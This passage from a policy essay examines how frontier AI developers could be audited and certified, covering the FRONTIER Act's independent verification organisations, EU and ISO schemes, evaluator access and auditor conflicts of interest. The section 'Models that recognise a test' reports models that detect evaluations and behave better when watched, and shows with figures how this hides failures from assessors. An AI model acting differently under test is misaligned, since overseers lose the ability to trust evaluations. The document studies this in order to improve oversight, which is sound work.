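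On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the signers, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The letter's only request, which did not yet call on anyone to slow down, was for the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

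The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports objections from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who said the companies "could just stop", and the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. That is a fair answer to Sinofsky, and it makes verification essential to what the signatories want. Answering Catalini would require verification methods that work even when a state doesn't cooperate.

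The US government could grant the request for support immediately. Baker and colleagues list what the money should fund, including pilot projects, trusted clusters and teams paid to attack the proposed systems. The signatories' own employers could also offer a cluster for trials without waiting for the government, which would partly address the accusation of bad faith.

The tools are only partly available. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) listed the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among what inspectors could verify then or soon. The 2026 experiments support this for single chips and small clusters. If companies in one country cooperated, a regulator could probably combine power meters, training records and whistleblower protection into a usable check on whether they were keeping to a slowdown. An agreement between rival states would need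 more, because Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances substantially.

Automated research is the hardest use to check. An AI agent that writes code or designs an experiment is running inference, and its power use looks much like that of a model serving customers. A limit on training could hold back the large models that such research leads to, but not the research itself. To detect the research, inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on, which is among the information developers most want to keep secret.

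## Auditing and certifying developers and models

Power meters and chip registries can show roughly how much computing a company did, but not what its AI agents were working on or whether its precautions were any good. An auditor who can read the company's records, question its staff and test its models has a better chance of finding out. For outsiders to rely on the auditor's conclusion, somebody has to write a standard to judge the company against, and an official body has to accredit auditors, which means confirming that they are competent and independent. The auditor then examines the company and issues a report or certificate, and a company that fails has to face some consequence.

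In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish.

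### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to test each new model for its ability to help design pathogens, and to hold back any model that scores above 80%. A new model scores 62%, and the developer releases it. Auditors checking compliance would confirm the score from the records and pass the developer. Auditors assessing adequacy would ask whether the test resembles what a real attacker would do, why the limit is 80% and whether the model could have scored higher with more effort.

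Checking that a company follows its own safety framework is much easier than judging whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares a compliance check to glancing at an essay to see that the student answered the question, which takes far less work than judging the argument. But a company with a vague framework can pass a compliance audit without doing much. A company can also weaken its framework before an audit, and the auditor will normally judge it by the weaker version. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years.

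The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which the table follows, would require the largest developers to undergo both a compliance audit and an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Standard | The developer's own framework | A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
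| Approval of the assessor | No licence; the auditor must have relevant expertise | Licence from the Under Secretary |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| After a bad result | The developer publishes a redacted report | The developer responds in writing and publishes a redacted report; the IVO refers imminent dangers to the Secretary |

The compliance auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems that the audit reasonably requires. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. Like the auditor in Illinois, the compliance auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" and explain any serious departures. The auditor would also have to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

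The bill is unclear about who gets the full compliance report. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy, even on request, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication. In a statement collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted some auditing provisions clarified, and these two clauses would be a good place to start.

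### How an IVO would get a licence

An organisation that wants to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must describe the tests and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them, and how its methods would keep up with new models. It must also name any subcontractors and give the qualifications of the people doing the work.

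The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Every element of the applicant's plan must also be adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This requirement may be impossible to meet if read literally, because an assessor can recommend improvements but can't impose them. A cautious Under Secretary could therefore refuse every applicant. "Reasonably likely to detect" would be a fairer test of an assessor's plan.

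The timetable is slow even if licensing goes well. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If reviewing applications then took six months, the first IVO would get its licence at the end of 2027. Existing very large developers would then have a year to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

### What the assessor sees and what follows

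An IVO would have a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules only if it tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access. Denying access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The assessment would cover both released models and those used internally, including for automated research.

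Each assessment would lead to a short exchange.

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

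If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier finding that the developer was safe enough, it must send a new report within seven days, and the exchange starts again with shorter deadlines. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

Sending the report to both parties at once makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings first, although the bill doesn't clearly stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft. The bill also doesn't clearly require the developer to fix anything. Its fines apply to a developer that hires no IVO, denies access, doesn't complete the required paperwork or misleads the government, but not to one whose precautions the IVO finds inadequate. Bullock complained that the June draft would let a developer receive a damning report and carry on, and that complaint therefore still mostly applies.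 The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for IVOs and may not give any power over developers.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. Many bad practices pose no such risk and would bring the developer only bad publicity. That publicity could still matter, since a customer might cancel a contract, and someone suing after an accident would want to know that the developer had ignored its assessor's advice.

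### How an IVO would lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from it, lost its independence, breached its other duties or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

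This last ground gives an IVO a good reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to list every weakness it can think of, because a long list protects its licence whatever goes wrong later. The developer would then have to guess which of, say, 200 recommendations the IVO is worried about. The Under Secretary's rules could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings.

An IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If a model carried out a cyberattack that cost $10 billion and injured nobody, the victims could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger.

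Some protection from liability is sensible, because no small firm could pay for a catastrophe and the best assessors might refuse the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity that covers careless work is very broad, and extending it to deliberate concealment is hard to defend. A cap on damages, perhaps a few times the IVO's yearly fees, would leave it with some liability without making the business uninsurable.

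### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large both are. In symbols, a model is acceptable if:

B > p × L

A model passes if its expected benefit (B) is greater than the probability of a catastrophe (p) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits in a year and might cause a $500 billion disaster. It passes if the chance of that disaster in the year is below 4%. A model with a 3% chance would therefore pass, although few people would accept that yearly risk of a disaster that size.

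The formula also doesn't account for cheap precautions. Suppose the developer could cut the risk from 3% to 1% by spending $100 million on security. That would reduce the expected loss by $10 billion, so it would be well worth the money for society, but the model already passes without it. A standard that required every precaution worth its cost would require this one, and it would be closer to the test courts apply in ordinary negligence cases.

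Calculating an expected loss requires someone to estimate its probability. For a $500 billion loss, the expected loss is $50 million if the probability is 0.01% and $50 billion if it is 10%. No existing test of a frontier model can reliably distinguish those two cases. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but AI has no comparable record of component failures.

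The benefits are also uncertain, and the developer knows the most about them and has the most reason to exaggerate them. The bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only what it adds to models already on the market. If a competitor sells a model nearly as good, the added benefit might be $1 billion instead of $20 billion, and the acceptable probability would fall from 4% to 0.2%. The people harmed by an attack may also get few of the benefits.

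Weighing risks against benefits is normal in regulation, and a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard for both developers and verifiers. But that standard is currently a single phrase, and two IVOs could measure it differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same company. The Under Secretary could address this through the minimum requirements for assessments that the bill calls for. These could include specific tests, a common way of counting benefits, and a limit on risk that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

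### Conformity assessment in the European Union

European product law has a much longer tradition of certification, and the AI Act builds on it. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, lending and public benefits. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and put the CE mark on it. National authorities can order the system off the market if the declaration is wrong.

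For most of these uses, the Act lets the supplier assess itself, although Fortune (2026) describes this assessment as external. Only some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already needed an outside check, must go to a notified body, an assessor approved by a national government. A bank's customers might therefore wrongly assume that an outsider had examined its compliant lending system.

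The chain has also lacked technical standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to turn the EU AI Act's general requirements into technical ones by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A supplier that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, so companies were counting on having the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so that companies would not have to comply before the standards existed. The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for rules on a harder subject, which looks optimistic given these delays.

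A CE mark on a hiring system does not certify the frontier model inside it, which the AI Office oversees. Fortune reports that the EU's code of practice calls for developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access for testing. The code excuses developers from independent evaluation if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers no reason to help train more of them.

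### ISO/IEC 42001

The easiest certification for AI companies to get today is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's management system for AI: who is responsible for what, how the organisation assesses risks and effects on people, and how it records and corrects problems. National accreditation bodies approve the firms that issue certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

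An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful to a business customer who wants to know that a supplier has somebody in charge of AI risk and a procedure for complaints. The scheme has a written standard, accredited assessors and the possibility of losing the certificate, which are nearly all the parts a certification system needs. But a certificate doesn't establish that any model is safe, which matters most for frontier models. The standard sets no limit on a model's ability to design weapons, and a company could follow its own procedure faithfully, accept a large risk and keep its certificate.

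### Standards backed by insurers

Insurers helped create product testing in the United States. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill began testing electrical equipment with support from fire insurers, who paid for the damage when such equipment caught fire. His laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark is still on many appliances.

The AI Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, is trying something similar for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers areas such as security, data protection and reliability. Auditors check an agent against the standard, and the results inform the insurance its owner can buy. An insurer has more reason than most certifiers to be strict, because a lax standard costs it money.

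Insurance encourages precautions best when losses are frequent enough to measure and small enough to insure. If an agent causes a $1 billion disaster and the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer bears only 5% of the loss, so it has little financial reason to demand precautions against losses above the limit. Insurers also have no claims records for AI catastrophes to use in setting prices. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that they require explicit coverage from frontier companies that sell to the government. Coverage would give insurers more interest in audits, but they would still lack claims data.

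### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to describe a good audit of a frontier developer. It came out alongside the launch of AVERI, an organization founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies.

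The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At level 1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mostly comment on only one system. At level 2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, but they want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon.

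Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, and rival governments would need that assurance before relying on an audit in a treaty. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have access resembling level 2 or better. But a right to see records doesn't by itself let auditors detect forged ones, so their reports would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

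The paper also recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire automatically when an assumption fails. For example, a finding from testing a model without internet access would lapse when the developer connected the model to the internet. That seems better suited to AI than a fixed three-year period. The paper also proposes an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit body to oversee them, with standards that the government approves. It models this arrangement on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

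| Result | What it attests | What it does not attest |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER compliance audit | The developer substantially followed its own framework | That the framework is good enough |
| Favourable IVO assessment | In one assessor's judgement, expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | That the risk is low |
| CE mark on a high-risk AI system | The system meets the AI Act's requirements, usually on the supplier's own assessment | That the frontier model inside it is safe |
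| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has a working system for managing AI | That any particular model is safe |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent met an insurer's standard | That it could not cause losses far above the policy limit |
| Audit at AVERI's level 1 | An outsider checked a system, mostly using the company's information | That the company hid nothing |

### What outside evaluators get in practice

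Outside evaluators currently negotiate their own contracts with each developer, usually on terms the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Readers often can't tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld.

Testers usually have little time with a model before its release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that month that some of OpenAI's testers had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. Three weeks is enough to run an existing set of tasks, but not to notice that the tasks are wrong for a new kind of model, design better ones and run those.

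Auditors have gained better access in some cases. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI let METR see the model's hidden reasoning and answered a list of questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR said that none of the other reports on its website were subject to this condition, which gave readers less reason to trust the findings even though the deeper access made them more informative.

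METR had more freedom in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR could read material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and its published review agreed with the main conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Of these examples, this is the closest to an audit of adequacy, though it was also voluntary and Anthropic chose the subject.

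The FRONTIER Act would improve these conditions for very large developers. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and could choose to report more often. The developer would have to publish each report with only permitted redactions. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary could read the full version and decide whether the redactions were proper.

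### Models that recognise a test

Better access doesn't help much if a model behaves differently when tested. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no severe misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little without new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access.

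A model that can recognise a test might behave well whether or not it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least part of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks. An assessor who runs 300 realistic tests has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Now suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The rate in testing falls to 0.1%, and the chance that the assessor sees nothing at all is:

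(1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 74%

The assessor would probably issue a clean report on a model that misbehaves in 1 task in 100. Running ten times as many tests would restore the 95% chance of seeing a failure, but the assessor would still underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten.

Assessors can reduce the problem by studying records of the model's real use, including inside the company, because those tasks looked less like tests. They can also examine its hidden reasoning and internal activity. Both methods require access that IVOs would have by right but that evaluators now have to request. Reports should also state how often the model seemed to recognise the tests, because a pass rate means little without that figure.

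### Private assessors or government testers

The FRONTIER Act's design draws heavily on "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed for AI in April 2023. Under their scheme, the government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators, who would compete to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators. The FRONTIER Act keeps the licences and the competition but gives IVOs less power, because they only assess and recommend.

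Supporters expect this market to produce the science that assessors lack. King thinks it would attract engineers from AI companies, people from the insurance industry and experts from government safety institutes. Each IVO would build a track record, and one with a reputation for slow or incompetent work would lose clients. An IVO could also change its methods much faster than an agency can change its rules. Fathom makes a similar case and adds that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

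Competition improves a service when customers can tell good work from bad, but the main evidence of a bad IVO assessment would be a catastrophe. If a poor assessment left one developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing one, the failure would take a century on average to show. Near misses such as the Hugging Face breach would reveal some failures sooner. But a developer could easily notice that an IVO was slow or expensive and might never learn that it had missed something, so developers would probably choose IVOs for speed and price more reliably than for rigour.

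The market would also be tiny, since roughly five companies would be very large developers at first. If three IVOs divided them up, each would have inside access to one or two companies and would need its own experts on biology, hacking and AI deception. A single government team could compare all five companies and notice that one lacked a precaution the other four had. The bill lets IVOs share some experts by subcontracting, but they could not share what they had learned from a client's secrets.

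No independent private market for assessment exists yet, so ARI wants the government to assess first and hand over the work gradually if one develops. Even then, the government would approve the assessors and keep the power to step in. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also proposes federal testing in a framework she published in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The draft SAFE AI Act goes further, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act still rely on IVOs.

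Government testers could start sooner, since they don't need to wait for a licensing system and a new industry. They can also use classified information about weapons that private assessors normally can't see. A team as large as the British institute's technical staff could put 20 people at each of the five companies. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

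It is harder to tell whether government or private testers are more independent. Government testers don't depend on a developer for income, but they work for an administration that may want a company to succeed or fail. The order against Fable makes that a practical concern. Private assessors with several clients and a legal right of access might find it easier to contradict officials, if their licences were hard to revoke for political reasons.

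For now, there is a stronger case for having government judge adequacy and private firms check compliance. Audit firms already know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, and many large developers would need the service. Judging adequacy takes scarce experts and methods that are still unsettled, so splitting the work among several small firms at the start would be wasteful. King, who prefers IVOs, also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply shared methods of measurement. If Congress chooses IVOs anyway, the Under Secretary, who would have the power to order extra assessments, could have a second IVO repeat the first one's work without seeing its conclusions. If the two often disagreed, that would cast doubt on the quality of both reports long before a catastrophe did.

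## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both Illinois's audit law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor in that position loses business by being strict. Without lying, it can keep a client by asking for fewer documents, accepting the first explanation it hears or calling a serious weakness minor, and nobody outside the company is likely to notice.

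Bullock expects Illinois's law to make auditors compete to cause AI companies the least trouble. Only the possibility of a lawsuit after an accident would then discourage a developer from hiring an auditor that approves everything. He hoped that federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest would prevent this.

One argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that they can pick a firm that understands their systems and that they trust with their secrets. Another is that an auditor that approves a dangerous model may lose the reputation its business depends on. But reputation protects the public best when clients want a strict auditor, as a company looking for investors might. A developer that buys an audit only because the law requires one has less reason to want a strict auditor.

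### The FRONTIER Act's safeguards

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer can't hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit. The Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Each year the Government Accountability Office would tell Congress how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

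These rules would stop a compliance auditor from owning shares in its client or earning a bonus for a favorable report, but the client could still pay it an ordinary fee. Suppose an IVO has two clients that each pay it $10 million a year. A harsh report on one of them could cost it half its income, even though its fee doesn't depend on the result.

The international code of ethics for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened when it regularly gets more than 15% of its fees from one large public client. IVOs could hardly stay below that threshold, because there are about five very large developers. An IVO that worked for all of them at equal fees and had no other business would get 20% of its income from each.

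The Government Accountability Office's first report would come too early to help much. It is due a year after the bill becomes law, when the first IVO might have only just received its licence and none would have assessed anyone. Later reports could be more useful, especially if they compared how severe each IVO's findings were with how often its clients rehired it.

Trahan's November 2026 revision lets the government assign evaluators to developers. Its effect depends heavily on how the full bill text handles payment, because a developer that negotiates the fee can still press for a cheaper and shallower assessment. Developers also need some right to object, because the assigned firm might work closely with a competitor.

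If officials assign evaluators, they could also punish a company they dislike by always sending it the harshest one. Choosing by lottery among qualified evaluators would prevent this, and there is good evidence on the effects of a lottery.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system of outside pollution audits. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and sent the state regulator an annual report. A factory could drop its auditor after a year. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

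Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old one. The table uses figures from *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that several of the economists belong to.

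| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees per audit | A central pool, a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

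Back-checks repeated the auditor's readings soon after the visit, using the same equipment and procedures. The researchers also ran them at plants under the old system to measure how accurate those reports were. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. Many of these auditors probably hadn't done all the tests, since a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees and plants were paying much less.

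False reports of compliance fell by 80% under the new system. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes the new reports as statistically equal to the truth, although J-PAL notes that they still clustered slightly below the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors. This also suggests that reputation had done little to keep them honest.

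About six months after the last audit visit, an independent survey found that plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected almost 10% of plants at least temporarily.

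In a second part of the experiment, retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. Duflo and colleagues think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped fund this study, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

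### From factories to AI developers

AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest, but back-checks are harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get about the same number, while two competent, honest assessors could disagree about whether a developer's precautions are adequate. A second team can still check parts of an AI audit, for example by rerunning a test of a model's hacking ability or checking whether the developer held a safety review on the date it gave. Back-checks would therefore work better on compliance audits than on an IVO's overall judgement.

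The experiment also changed several things at once, including the size of the fee, so the main result doesn't show how much each change contributed. A legislature that adopted central payment without the back-checks might get most of the 80% fall in false reports, or very little of it.

Honest reports are also more likely to change behaviour when a regulator can act on them. Gujarat's regulator could already impose severe penalties but lacked reliable information. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government might get that information and still be unable to make a developer correct a weakness unless the danger was imminent. Independent auditors would still improve the reports, and customers and courts could use them, but there is less reason to expect the change in behaviour seen in Gujarat.

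### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has already tried an AI audit law. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but the employer or the software company can pay for the audit.

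For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some surely used no such tool, and the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in a hiring decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does that, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

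The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

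The city's rules on auditor independence made little difference because so few employers published an audit and the department rarely looked for missing ones. Frontier AI laws should be easier to enforce, because a compute threshold leaves a company less room to exempt itself than a test of human discretion does, and an official can check a few dozen developers one by one. But a regulator that only waits for complaints could have the same problem as the city, particularly with models that a developer uses internally.

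### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Three agencies dominated the market, and a bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the agencies were "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It blamed pressure from paying clients and the pursuit of market share, along with poor models, too few staff and weak public oversight. Competition between a few AI assessors could also lower standards if developers choose their own assessors. A market of three IVOs and five developers would be even more concentrated.

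Aircraft certification goes a step further, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on the agency's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the aircraft and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient". In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA reported undue pressure.

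An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Delegation saved the FAA work, but the agency no longer understood enough to notice what Boeing had left out. An AI regulator that relies on private assessors therefore needs its own experts to question their reports. The July bill is weak on this point because it provides no money for the Under Secretary's office.

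### Remedies when there are few assessors

Each of the common remedies deals with part of the problem.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Government assigns the auditor | A fair procedure and a list of qualified firms | Officials favour or punish a company; too few firms to choose from |
| A levy on developers pays auditors | A fee on developers and an office to manage it | Developers still choose lenient auditors |
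| Developers must change auditors regularly | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems | The next auditor is no stricter, or there isn't one |
| Auditors are liable for bad work | Insurance and higher fees | The harm exceeds what the auditor can pay |
| A public body inspects auditors | Expert inspectors | Inspectors examine the paperwork and miss poor judgement |

Assigning auditors to companies has been politically difficult. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to many securities. The final law replaced the board with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never adopted the idea. AI companies would also object because an assigned assessor would get access to secrets worth billions of dollars.

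Paying auditors through a central levy would cost companies of this size little. If assessing each developer cost $10 million a year, a levy on five developers would have to raise $50 million a year. The smallest company in the top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, and its share of the levy would be about 0.3% of that. Congress would have to add the levy to the July bill.

Regular changes of auditor suit a larger market. With three IVOs, a developer would soon return to the first one, and scarce experts would have to spend time learning unfamiliar systems after each change. American accounting law has a milder rule that would work better here. The partner in charge of a public company's audit must change every five years, but the firm can stay.

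Liability has a similar problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its work for the energy company Enron led to a criminal conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned. Its collapse left four large accounting firms. If one of three IVOs collapsed, the market would lose a third of its IVOs. A cap on damages would reduce that risk without granting the near-total immunity in the July bill.

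Public inspection works even with a single assessor. In 2023 inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 46% of the company audits they reviewed, the audit firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately includes some riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, inspection seems to find a lot of bad work without fixing the problems of a system in which clients choose and pay their auditors.

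The FRONTIER Act already has most of what inspection would need. IVOs must keep their supporting material for five years and show it to the Under Secretary on request. But nothing requires the Under Secretary to ask for it, or to use the power to order repeat assessments. Congress could require back-checks of a random 20% of reports, as in Gujarat. If five developers each had two reports a year, two of the ten would be back-checked. An IVO that was too lenient in all six of its reports on one client over three years would have about a 74% chance (1 − 0.8^6) of facing at least one back-check. CAISI's testers could do the back-checks, so there would be no need to find another qualified private firm.

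For the largest developers, back-checks and payment from a levy therefore look practical now. Random assignment would add less while only two or three firms could do the job. A simpler rule would be to appoint each IVO for a fixed term, perhaps three years, during which only the Under Secretary could dismiss it. The developer could still choose a firm it trusted but couldn't fire it for a harsh report. The IVO might still soften its reports in the hope of reappointment, so the government would have to choose the IVO for the next term.

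Compliance audits are different because more developers need them and ordinary audit firms could learn to do them. For these audits, a regulator could copy nearly the whole Gujarat system, including the lottery. The fee would have to cover the cost of the work. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was almost twice what plants had been paying.

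## Watermarks and content credentials

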